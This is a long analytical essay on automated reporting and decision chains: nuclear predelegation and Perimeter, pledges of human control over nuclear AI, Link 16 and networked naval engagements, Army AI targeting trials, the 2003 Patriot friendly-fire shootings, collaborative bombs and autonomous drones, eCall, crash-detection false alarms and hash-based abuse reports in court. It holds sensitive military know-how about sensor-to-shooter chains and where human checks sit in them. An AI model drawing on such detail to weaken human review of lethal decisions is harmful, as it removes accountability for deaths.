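Under predelegation, the main American alternative to automation, named officers receive authority before any attack to launch if stated conditions are met. Blair dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. Their conditions resembled Perimeter's, notably the loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on home soil.

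Suppose a communications failure and an accidental explosion had made it seem, wrongly, that the conditions for launch were met. After an American launch, an investigator could have asked the general why he believed Washington was gone, and the president why he had trusted the general on those terms. After a Perimeter launch by the duty officers in Yarynich's account, the investigator could have asked the officers what their instruments showed and whether they had considered waiting. The Soviet leader, still alive because no one had attacked Moscow, could have explained why he switched the system on. If Perimeter had been fully automatic, the leader and the designers would still have had to answer for the rule, but no one would have judged the particular case.

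Accountability of this kind is possible only if people survive to hold an inquiry. It also matters before a launch, because an officer who expects to explain a decision has a reason to doubt the instrument readings.

Predelegation is also dangerous, mainly because it lets more people start a war. President Kennedy's advisers considered the arrangements he had inherited from Eisenhower "an unauthorized launch waiting to happen". Kennedy neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones, because he feared losing standing with the military. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, was certain that he had the authority to send the launch order if the lines to Kennedy failed. If he had sent it, investigators would have known at once who gave the order, but they could have argued for years about who had authorized it, because only a former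 president had signed the letters.

Perimeter avoided this ambiguity in peacetime. By the usual account, nobody below the top leadership could use it until a leader had activated it in a crisis. But activating it was a kind of conditional delegation, so Soviet and American practice differed less than Blair suggests when he claims that the Soviets rejected predelegation.

### Promises to keep people in charge

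Since 2024, several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as militaries adopt AI. The preamble to the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes two of these promises, one from the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 16 November 2024 and the other from a joint affirmation by France and the United Kingdom. The U.S. Congress included a related policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025.

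Two newer statements date from late 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* covers an Indian delegate's speech on 19 October. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* covers a declaration on 4 December by the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

| Commitment | Central wording | Legal force | Covers warnings? | Covers relayed orders? |
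|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | No | No |
| France and United Kingdom | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | National policy | Yes, if critical | Yes, if critical |
| U.S. defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities | Statement of policy in domestic law | Not expressly | Yes |
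| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding on states | Not named | Yes |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Statement of national position | No | No |
| Parties to the ban treaty, December 2026 | A call for human control that names "early warning systems" | Political declaration | Yes | Yes |

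The American and Chinese wording rules out a machine that decides on war by itself, and it would rule out the automatic version of Perimeter if Russia accepted the same wording. It permits almost everything else described in this section. A government could let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, and, once a person had approved, let rockets relay the order without going through any crew.

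That is a large gap, because warnings can help determine whether a launch order is issued. In the Soviet system, the order could not be issued without a "missile attack" signal, and signals of a large attack might go straight to the highest commanders before lower posts had confirmed them. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep opponents guessing. If Russia followed the doctrine literally, a president would have a few minutes to decide based on automated messages, and this would still count as a human decision.

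The French and British wording covers both "informing and executing", which closes most of the gap. But the word "critical" weakens it by letting each government decide which messages qualify. NORAD's engineers probably would not have called a routine line test critical.

The Assembly's resolution is broader in another way because it covers whole systems, including those without AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Early warning may fall under "command, control and communications", but the resolution does not mention it.

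No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for it and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that every other nuclear-armed state abstained.

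By voting against the resolution, Britain, France and the United States showed that they would rather define human control for themselves. But a vote against it is poor evidence that a government wants machines to decide. Britain and France have themselves made a promise that is at least as demanding, and the American vote did not withdraw the 2024 statement with China. The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for 2026, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the ban treaty conference that December, where the parties adopted the only one of the six declarations that names early-warning systems.

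## Target data sent from sensors to weapons

Conventional forces constantly exchange target data over sensor-to-shooter links, which carry it from a detecting system to a weapon or its crew. The link from a Sentinel radar to a Stinger crew is a simple example. Larger networks connect dozens of radars to dozens of weapons, and the people who fire may know nothing about a target except what they received by radio.

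### What a Link 16 message contains

Link 16 is a NATO data link for ships, aircraft and missile batteries. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a joint manual for newcomers, calls it TADIL J, the U.S. services' name for it at the time. The radios divide every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots, and planners decide in advance which units may transmit in which slots. No central station runs the network, so it keeps working when any one unit drops out.

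Most of the traffic is fixed-format messages, in which each group of bits has a set meaning. An air track message reports an aircraft's position and what the sender takes it to be. The manual gives "air, friend, fighter, combat air patrol, FA-18, Canada" as an example of an identity. Other messages are used to send commands, assign missions to fighters, pair weapons with targets, or report that a unit is already engaging a target. Because orders and reports have different formats, the receiving computer can tell them apart without interpreting any text.

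Each track also has a quality score from 0 to 15. A 0 means the track didn't come from a live sensor, and a 15 requires a position accurate to within 50 feet. The score measures only the accuracy of the position, so a track can score 15 and have the wrong identity.

Part of the chain of command is built into the network's settings. Some units, such as control aircraft, can direct others, while fighters have little or no ability to do so. A fighter that detects something reports it to its controller, which compares the report with the tracks it already holds and issues a new track only if none matches. Fighters can also swap targets among themselves on a separate channel. This bypasses the controller, but it is authorised because planners set up the channel deliberately.

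Every unit also regularly transmits its own encrypted position and identity. The manual describes this as one of the link's most important benefits, because it can prevent forces from shooting at their own side. It only protects units with a working terminal.

### Firing on another ship's track

Link 16 distributes finished tracks, while the U.S. Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability distributes the radar measurements themselves. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, explains that each ship's computer combines the measurements from all the ships and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. The resulting track is precise enough that a ship can launch a missile and guide it to a target the ship's own radar never acquires.

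The Navy first did this in June 1994 near Puerto Rico, when the cruiser USS *Anzio* engaged a drone using radar data from another cruiser, USS *Cape St. George*. One caption in the article swaps the two ships. A track passes through six steps between one ship's radar and the other's missile.

1. *Detection.* *Cape St. George*'s radar measures the drone's position, and the network distributes the measurements automatically. Her crew can leave the network, but then they withhold all their data, not just one doubtful track.
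2. *Combination.* *Anzio*'s computer merges the measurements into a track. No operator takes part.
3. *Identification.* Software applies rules about speed, distance from borders and airways, and replies to identification signals. A person can intervene here only in advance, because an operator on one designated ship can set the rules for the whole network.
4. *Order.* *Anzio* orders the engagement. This is the best place for a person to stop the attack, provided the ship's settings leave the order to a person.
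5. *Support.* *Cape St. George*'s radar immediately starts to update the track more often. It does so automatically, so her crew need not agree.
6. *Launch.* *Anzio* fires the missile and guides it with the other ship's data.

If the target had been an airliner, *Anzio*'s captain could have explained the decision to fire, but only *Cape St. George*'s captain, who had no part in that decision, could have explained the radar data behind it. An investigator would have needed the records of both ships.

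The article says firing on remote data is "essentially transparent" to the operators, meaning they work much as they would with their own radar, and presents this as a strength. Operators may then forget that they are relying on someone else's radar, but the system's display shows which sensors are contributing to a track, so they can check.

False tracks are a bigger problem for a network than for a single ship. A crew can tolerate one false track an hour, but if five ships each produce one and the network shares them all, every crew sees five an hour. The designers therefore added more processing to filter them out.

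The evidence that this works comes largely from the laboratory that designed the system and ran the tests. The first target was a fairly easy, high-flying drone, and the testers had put *Anzio* in a mode that forced it to use the other ship's data. Harder tests followed, and the laboratory reports that the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets in almost all cases. Ten years later, ships still had difficulty using the system fully. *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, an assessment from around 2004, attributes this to poor interoperability with the ships' combat systems and with tactical data links.

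### Connecting the services

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the U.S. Defense Department's programme to connect sensors and weapons across all the services, so that an Army howitzer could fire on a target that another service's aircraft had found. It is a collection of projects. The Air Force's main contribution is the Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army has tested its own contributions in a series of trials called Project Convergence.

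*Fighting Today's Peer/Near-Peer Fight with Today's Technology*, a staff college paper by Air Force majors Phillips, Taylor and Vincent, describes the normal planning cycle for air attacks that such a network might replace, in which intelligence analysts, lawyers and planners vet a list of targets before the aircraft take off. The majors expect China to disrupt headquarters by jamming communications and manipulating data. They would therefore let airborne computers direct nearby forces, provided the computers keep to the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the limits on civilian harm.

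That would be a very broad standing authorisation, and the paper's own argument counts against it, because an enemy who can manipulate the data on American networks can mislead an automated system as well as a headquarters. The majors also suggest that automated targeting might kill more civilians than human planners at first and far fewer later. They support this with a graph whose curves they label hypothetical.

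### Twenty seconds at Yuma

The first Project Convergence trials took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in September 2020. C4ISRNET's *US Army uses satellites to affect the state of the battlefield* (2020) outlines the longest chain in simplified form. A satellite photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station. An AI system called Prometheus detected threats in the images and produced targeting data, which travelled to Yuma by satellite link. A second AI system there, Firestorm, recommended a weapon, and a human operator approved the recommendation before the data went on.

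The operator is the first person in that chain to make a decision. By then, software has found and located the target and chosen a weapon to use against it. The U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* describes Firestorm as both recommending and assigning weapons, so the operator's approval is the step that turns a recommendation into an order.

Approval is a better safeguard if the operator can look at the original image. In a later American exercise, Scarlet Dragon, satellites sent other machines compact estimates of a target's location, because high-resolution images took longer to transmit. *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022), published in a Canadian peace organisation's Ploughshares Monitor, describes this as a further move away from meaningful human control. That may be too strong, since analysts could still request the images, but an operator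 who has only a coordinate and a label can check very little.

The Army has reported very short times, but they don't all measure the same interval. C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army’s futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* reports Army officials' claim that they had cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering an engagement from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The result depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, gave a time of "less than 20 seconds" from detection until the artillery opened fire, which includes an extra step. He later spoke more loosely of "tens of seconds" against "tens of minutes".

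All these figures come from the Army, and they measure speed rather than whether the targets were correct. In *Lessons learned*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Roque describes "multiple misfires" during the demonstration for senior leaders on 23 September and says they prompted the Army to look at changes to its network.

At a conference on the law of future war that Breaking Defense covered, Murray raised the most difficult question about the trials, which was how a commander in a fast war would establish that an attack was lawful. He recalled that throughout his career a commander had stood at a map with officers for intelligence, operations and fire support, and with a lawyer who "always got a say", but that in a fast war nobody would have even 30 seconds for that. Neither Murray nor the speakers after him had an answer.

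The commander formally keeps the authority, but the decision has to be made either in advance, through a standing authorisation that the lawyer reviews before the battle, or by the operator at the screen, who has the least time and probably the least information. The Yuma chain combined the two. Software applied criteria that people had set beforehand, and one operator approved the result.

Murray wanted a person involved in any decision to use lethal force against a human being, but he saw less need for one when the target was a drone or a missile. If a hundred drones arrived together, he doubted that anyone could make a hundred separate decisions in time. But a machine must first correctly determine whether anyone is on board, which Patriot batteries twice failed to do in 2003.

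### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The batteries had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

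Breaking Defense attributes these deaths to Patriots in automated mode, but the British inquiry gives a different account of the Tornado. According to its published summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. The summary calls the battery "autonomous" in the sense that it was working without its normal connection to battalion headquarters.

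Three things had gone wrong, and the first was identification. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the cockpit might not have displayed a warning.

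The battery didn't receive the machine-sent message that would have saved the aircraft. A second, unencrypted form of IFF could have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. defence secretary, found that the encrypted form had performed "very poorly" across the war. Training exercises had shown the same weakness many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

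Automatic operation was another factor. The board describes the Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic" and its operators as trained to trust the software. This procedure suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. Murray later praised experimental software that identified targets with about 98.8 per cent accuracy, comparing it with the 80 per cent that the Army used to accept from tank gunners. A 1.2 per cent error rate over 41,000 friendly flights would mean nearly 500 mistakes.

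The operators' skills had weakened too. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had let some of the skills for tracking aircraft "atrophy". A person decided to fire at the Tornado, but training had prepared that person to accept the machine's output.

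The third problem was *missing links*. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider airspace, and the inquiry suspected that the poor connection also explained the missing IFF codes. The Defense Science Board found that the problem went well beyond this battery. The links and software that the various air defence systems needed to share and match their tracks were "simply not there", though planners tended to assume that the systems did this.

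The British findings allow a rough ranking of the three factors. A working IFF reply *would* have prevented the shooting. If the crew had waited, the computer would *probably* have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. A better picture of the airspace would have made the crew *more likely* to recognise it. Identification therefore mattered most, and the evidence that the missing links caused the deaths is the weakest.

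The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. The inquiry criticised those rules, the computer's criteria, the training and the planning of air routes, but its summary names nobody responsible for them. The crew were working under a standing authorisation, so the people to question were those who wrote it.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly-fire incidents at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft (the F/A-18 and the Tornado) and nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions. It also wanted better links, which would have helped the Tornado only if someone else on the network had better data.

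### Why four reports may count as one

Better links can also make a mistake look more certain. Suppose a radar wrongly labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and sends the track to four batteries. Each battery displays the track and reports it as hostile to battalion headquarters. An officer there may well take the four reports as confirmation, although they agree on position, speed and identity only because all four are copies of the same radar track.

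In an invented example, a radar picks up 10,000 unclear tracks, of which 100 are missiles and 9,900 are harmless. It labels 95 per cent of the missiles hostile, but also 5 per cent of the harmless tracks. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are real, so a single hostile report has a 16 per cent chance of being right.

| Where the four hostile reports come from | Missiles that all four report | Harmless tracks that all four report | Chance that the track is a missile |
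|---|---|---|---|
| Four radars whose errors are unrelated | 81 | 0.06 | 99.9% |
| One radar, whose track all four batteries repeat | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Four radars that share one bad rule | 81 | 99 | 45% |

In the first row, headquarters will be wrong about a harmless track only if all four radars independently make the same mistake. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about six in a million, so four reports are excellent evidence. In the second row, headquarters is as likely to be wrong with four reports as with one, but it will probably feel far more confident.

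The last row is based on the assumption that 1 per cent of harmless tracks fit a rule so broad that every radar labels them hostile. The officer is then wrong more often than right, even though the radars are separate. The Patriot criteria of 2003 were a shared rule of this kind. A second Patriot with its own radar but the same software might well have misclassified the Tornado too.

In June 1980, disagreement between screens helped expose NORAD's false missile counts. Modern networks are designed to give everyone the same picture, which removes that clue. The remedy is to send the source along with the track and to count sensors instead of reports, which the contributing-sensor display in the Navy's system makes possible. This safeguard will matter more as software takes over the comparison. Under the revised U.S. targeting doctrine of 2026, AI is expected to corroborate target data by comparing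 data from several platforms, which works only if those platforms made their own observations.

### Two bombs that agreed on their targets and missed

The Patriot crew acted on a wrong identification. In December 2020, by contrast, two U.S. Air Force bombs selected their targets as intended but didn't attack them.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) describes a demonstration from Golden Horde, a programme to make weapons cooperate in flight. An F-16 released bombs that made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand gave the jammer a lower priority, so the bombs passed it over and agreed on the two most important targets. However, each bomb then flew to a failsafe location instead of those targets.

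The laboratory said the cause was an "improper weapon software load". The planning software never sent its guidance commands to the navigation system. The rules and the radio link between the bombs had worked, but messaging failed inside the weapon. The programme's principal investigator said his team understood the root cause. A second official account, DVIDS's *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*, dates the drop to 13 December, two days earlier than the laboratory does.

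The laboratory called the test a success although the bombs missed their intended targets. The failsafe did work. Somebody had decided in advance where a bomb should go if it received no new target, and both went there. That is reassuring on a test range, but in a war, a location that was empty when the planner chose it might no longer be empty when the bomb arrives.

The bombs could only carry out "plays", the programme's term for set behaviours from an approved list that they switch on when stated conditions arise. The laboratory therefore called the bombs semi-autonomous. People had authorised the priorities and the plays, but the bombs chose particular targets by exchanging messages that nobody reviewed in flight.

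Later tests again allowed for human involvement. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes a May 2021 test in which a ground station sent six bombs in flight a new high-priority target and directed them to act on it. The laboratory presented this as a way to connect such weapons to JADC2. The same channel could carry a correction from a person or an error from another machine, and the bombs could not distinguish between them by checking for a valid code.

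### Agents, swarms and drones without a link

Golden Horde also shows how a drone swarm can share targets. The drones form a mesh network, in which each can relay data for the others, so one drone's detections are available to all. They then divide the targets among themselves so that they don't all attack the same one. Such a swarm is vulnerable to a severe form of the four-battery problem, because one drone's false detection could send the others to the wrong place within seconds, with no headquarters in between to check the source of the report.

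The Pentagon's newest network puts AI agents between sensors and commanders. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said "an interoperable network of AI agents" would give commanders faster access to information. He promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Another Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

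These are official statements of intent about decisions. They don't commit anyone to reviewing each message between agents, which would slow the network considerably. If one agent summarises an image, a second turns the summary into a target and a third recommends a weapon, the commander may approve a decision that rests on three messages nobody has read. The format of those messages will matter a lot, because Link 16 uses format to separate orders from reports, and agents that exchange ordinary sentences would need another reliable way to do so.

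In Ukraine, some weapons reportedly attack without a communications link. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, cites two cases from 2026. In the first, Ukrainian forces reportedly used ten "Terminator" drones that lost their link, found targets with their onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. This account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Developers have an interest in showing that their products work under jamming, and Areej offers no independent confirmation. His account also doesn't show that the drones shared targets with one another.

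In the second case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July, and its wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Although they were judging an enemy's weapon, their inference is reasonable, because a drone with no antenna could hardly have received orders by radio in flight. It remains unknown whether the software chose the victims or only steered towards a place that somebody had entered before launch.

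Such a drone carries both its sensor and its weapon, so no target message crosses a network where an officer could question it or a headquarters could record it. Whoever launched the drone was the last person who could have stopped the attack.

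## Automatic reports to police and emergency services

Machines also report to civilian authorities. In Europe, a crashed car can call emergency services automatically, and phones, burglar alarms and online storage services send similar reports. Most of these reports reach a dispatcher or police officer, who decides how to respond. Many reports are false or unchecked, so recipients have added their own rules about what a machine's message may trigger.

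### The car that calls 112

*Regulation (EU) 2015/758* defines eCall as an emergency call from a vehicle to 112, the European emergency number.

1. Sensors in the car detect a serious crash, or someone in the car starts the call by hand.
2. The car's equipment composes a fixed set of data and sends it over a public mobile network to an emergency call centre.
3. The same call opens a voice channel between the centre and the people in the car.
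4. An operator reads the data, talks to anyone who can answer and decides what help to send.

The data definition from ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, includes the time, the vehicle's identification number, its location and direction, its type of fuel or battery and, optionally, the number of passengers. Three yes-or-no fields show whether sensors or a person started the call, whether it is a test or a real emergency, and whether the operator can trust the position. The equipment must mark the position as doubtful unless it is accurate to within 150 metres with 95 per cent confidence.

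An eCall test message differs from an emergency message in only one field. NORAD's line tests of 1980 were similarly close to its attack warnings, and NORAD gave up that design after the false alerts. The design is much safer in eCall, because an operator who mistakes a test for a crash can ask the driver what happened.

The voice channel lets the operator ask whether anyone is hurt, which the sensors can't detect because they register only the impact. If nobody speaks after a manual call, someone may have pressed the button by accident, but silence after an automatic call is more likely to mean that the people in the car can't answer.

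EU legislators, rather than the driver, authorised automatic eCalls in advance by making the equipment compulsory in all new types of cars and light commercial vehicles, as the European Parliament's *Type-approval requirements for the deployment of the eCall in-vehicle system* (2015) explains. The requirement took effect for new vehicle types on 1 April 2018, six months after the emergency centres had to be ready, according to the European Commission's *eCall (RP 2026)*.

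The law also limits this standing authorisation to prevent the system from being used to track the car. Under Article 6 of the regulation, nobody outside the system may have access to the data before a call starts. The car may send only the standard minimum data, and the system must store the data so that they can be permanently deleted.

eCall now has to move to newer networks because its original standards rely on 2G and 3G, which most mobile operators in the EU plan to switch off, according to the European Commission. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024) therefore updated the standards. Particle.news' news summary *Vodafone Sets September 2028 2G Shutdown* reports that 4G and 5G eCall became compulsory for newly developed vehicle types on 1 January 2026 and will apply to all new registrations from 1 January 2027.

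3G4G's *Next Generation eCall Finally Moves to 4G and 5G* (2026) recalls earlier worries about millions of vehicles already on the road that depend on the old networks and could lose eCall unless someone replaces their equipment. A missing eCall is harder to notice than a false one because nobody at the emergency centre knows that a car tried to call.

### Skiers who had not crashed

In late 2022, Apple added a similar function to the iPhone 14 and its newest watches. If the device detects what seems to be a severe car crash, it calls the emergency services unless the user responds within 20 seconds, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to False Crash Detection Report* (2023). The user is the best person to check whether the call is needed, since nobody else knows as quickly whether they are hurt.

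The check failed on ski slopes, where phones sometimes mistook skiers' sudden stops and frequent falls for car crashes. Eastman, in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, reports from Summit County, Colorado, that many skiers had no idea their phones were calling. Dispatchers there answered automated calls, in several languages, saying that the phone's owner had had a hard fall or crash.

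SiliconANGLE's *iPhone 14 car crash detection is now being triggered by people skiing* (2022) reports that dispatchers in one county received 71 automated crash notifications from its four ski areas during one week in December. None involved an emergency. GearJunkie lists five Colorado counties with record numbers of automated calls.

A dispatcher rang the skier back after each call, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked ski patrollers to check the location, according to The Colorado Sun. Trina Dummer, who ran the county's emergency call centre, told the paper she didn't think any of the calls had ever been an actual emergency. But she also said, "We are not in the practice of disregarding calls."

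Her caution makes sense, because if one call in 25 were genuine, a run of 71 false ones would still happen about one time in 18. Hundreds of false calls would suggest that genuine ones are even rarer, but they could not prove that the next skier was unhurt. Calling back is an easy way to check, and it returns the decision to a person.

False calls are a greater burden in a small place. Cook County in Minnesota has about 5,200 permanent residents and one dispatcher on duty at a time, who is also responsible for the inmates in the building. In FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*, a county official estimated that the county had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls. Apple wrote the rule that triggered those calls, but county staff had to handle them.

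### Police who wait for a witness

Burglar alarms were sending police false reports long before phones did. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms* (2007), a guide for American police, estimates that 94 to 98 per cent of alarm calls are false. A cat can trigger a motion detector, and an owner who forgets the code can set off the alarm.

Some police forces adopted a policy called verified response. At the end of 2000, police in Salt Lake City stopped going to ordinary burglar alarms unless a private guard or another witness had found signs of a break-in. Officers then attended about 90% fewer alarm calls. They still went directly to hold-up and panic alarms, which a person sets off.

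The policy moved the cost of checking alarms from the police to alarm owners, who choose the equipment and can maintain it. It also delays the response to real burglaries, because police now set out only after somebody has checked. That delay is reasonable when nearly every alarm is false and most involve only a risk to property, but it would not be for eCall, where a few minutes can decide whether someone survives.

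### Reports that nobody at the company has read

American technology companies report images of child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. Google alone sent 547,875 of these "CyberTips" in 2020. The federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes how Google produces them.

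1. A trained employee or contractor views a file and classifies it as illegal.
2. Software turns the file into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and Google adds the hash to a database.
3. When a user uploads a file, software computes its hash and looks for a match in the database.
4. If it finds one, Google sends a report to NCMEC, usually with the file. Sometimes a person at Google checks the file first, but often nobody does.
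5. NCMEC makes the report available to the police force that seems to be responsible.

In Stephen Johnson's case, software sent nineteen reports without human review. NCMEC's computers then ran a preliminary investigation and forwarded the results, again without human input. The reports passed through a regional task force to a detective in Washington, who was apparently the first person to look at Johnson's copies of the files.

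No law requires Google to scan its users' files for child sexual abuse material, so the decision to search is the company's own. But once Google knows of such material, a federal law passed by Congress requires the company to report it.

On its reporting form, NCMEC asks whether the company viewed the entire contents of the file. In *United States v. Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024), Google had answered "No" and explained that a person had previously viewed another file with the same hash. NCMEC didn't open the file either. It labelled the report "Unconfirmed" and sent it to the New York State Police.

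A single report can include both files that an employee has opened and files that no employee has. In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a report covered 156 files and identified the 31 that a Google employee had opened. A detective in Virginia later opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant, which led to the legal dispute. She would probably have avoided it if she had started with the 31.

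Automation has also produced reports that the police cannot use. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports during 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected for training AI models. An NCMEC official complained that these reports didn't show where the material came from, so investigators could not act on them. Amazon replied that the data came from outside sources, that it had no further details, and that it deliberately over-reported to avoid missing cases. Over-reporting takes a company little effort because NCMEC and the police do most of the sorting.

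### Whether police need a warrant to look

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search. It restricts only the government, so under the private-search doctrine the police may repeat a private company's search without a warrant, provided they go no further. This is why the question on NCMEC's form matters in court. A detective who views a file that a Google employee has already viewed is repeating the company's search, but if only software has compared hashes, the detective may be going further.

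Courts rely on two Supreme Court cases about parcels. In *Walter* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake, and its employees read the descriptions on them. The FBI then watched the films without a warrant, which the Court held went beyond the employees' private search. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. The Court held that a federal agent could take the bags out again because it was virtually certain that he would find nothing else of significance.

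Federal appeals courts have disagreed about which parcel a matched file resembles. The Eleventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) left three courts on each side.

| Court and case | Did police need a warrant? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, *Reddick* (2018) | No | A match is so accurate that police learn nothing new |
| Sixth Circuit, *Miller* (2020) | No | A computer compares files more exactly than a person can |
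| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* (2021) | Yes | Police learned details that the company's report lacked |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* (2024) | Yes | The match showed only that two hashes agreed |
| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes | An unopened file is like a sealed envelope |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* (July 2026) | No | A person had already judged the same content |
| D.C. Circuit, *Johnson* (July 2026) | Left open | The match may not have been exact |

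Much of the disagreement is about how much a match reveals. The Second Circuit compared the hash to the descriptions on the film boxes. Google apparently hadn't kept the original image, so neither the company nor the police could tell from the match what either file showed. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the comparison, writing that the hash "*is* the content" because software computes it from the same ones and zeros that form the picture. That goes too far, since nobody can rebuild a picture from 32 characters, but a hash does identify a file far more reliably than a label on a box. The court's better argument was that police may look more closely at something a private party has already examined, as long as they don't look at anything else.

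The judges also disagreed about whether Google had, in effect, examined the defendant's file. Its employee had viewed a copy in somebody else's account, and the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits held that this could not remove the defendant's privacy in his own unopened copy. The Eleventh Circuit thought the match itself supplied the link to the defendant. Viewing the other copy had shown the employee what the defendant's copy contained, but had not required opening it.

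The courts had different evidence about the accuracy of hash matching. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit cited odds of about one in nine quintillion that two different files would share a hash. The Fourth Circuit objected that the government had offered no evidence about Google's own system, while a Google employee's affidavit stated that the system could also find "very similar" images. In *Brillhart*, the Eleventh Circuit could rely on an investigator's uncontradicted testimony in the trial court that files with the same hash are the same file.

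Even perfect matching would show only that two files are identical. The report's accuracy also depends on whether the first employee classified the original correctly. In *Maher*, Google's manager did not identify that employee, and because the original image was apparently gone, nobody could check the classification.

The *Johnson* case raised the issue of inexact matches. Google's video software can flag a file if any part of it matches part of a known video, or if the file is a slightly altered version of one. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private-search doctrine to such a match, and it declined to do so. The comparison with an identical copy is much weaker for these matches, because a video with one matching section may also contain private scenes that nobody at Google has seen.

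In a concurring opinion in *Johnson*, Judge Randolph argued that Johnson could not reasonably expect privacy because Google had told its users it could monitor their files and would report illegal material. The Second and Fourth Circuits had rejected similar arguments. The Fourth Circuit pointed out that hotel guests know a cleaner may come in, but don't expect the police to follow without a warrant. That comparison is persuasive, especially because Google's terms in *Maher* also told users not to assume that it reviewed their content.

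The split has affected verdicts less than one might expect. The convictions in *Maher*, *Lowers* and *Johnson* all stood. In *Maher* the police had reasonably believed that they needed no warrant, and in *Lowers* the decisive evidence turned up months later through a series of other events. In *Johnson* the detective had already opened a few files when a prosecutor told him to seek a warrant. His application used nothing he had seen in them. A magistrate judge agreed that there were good grounds for a search but refused to sign because he thought no warrant was necessary. The appeals court held that the detective could rely on the magistrate judge's advice.

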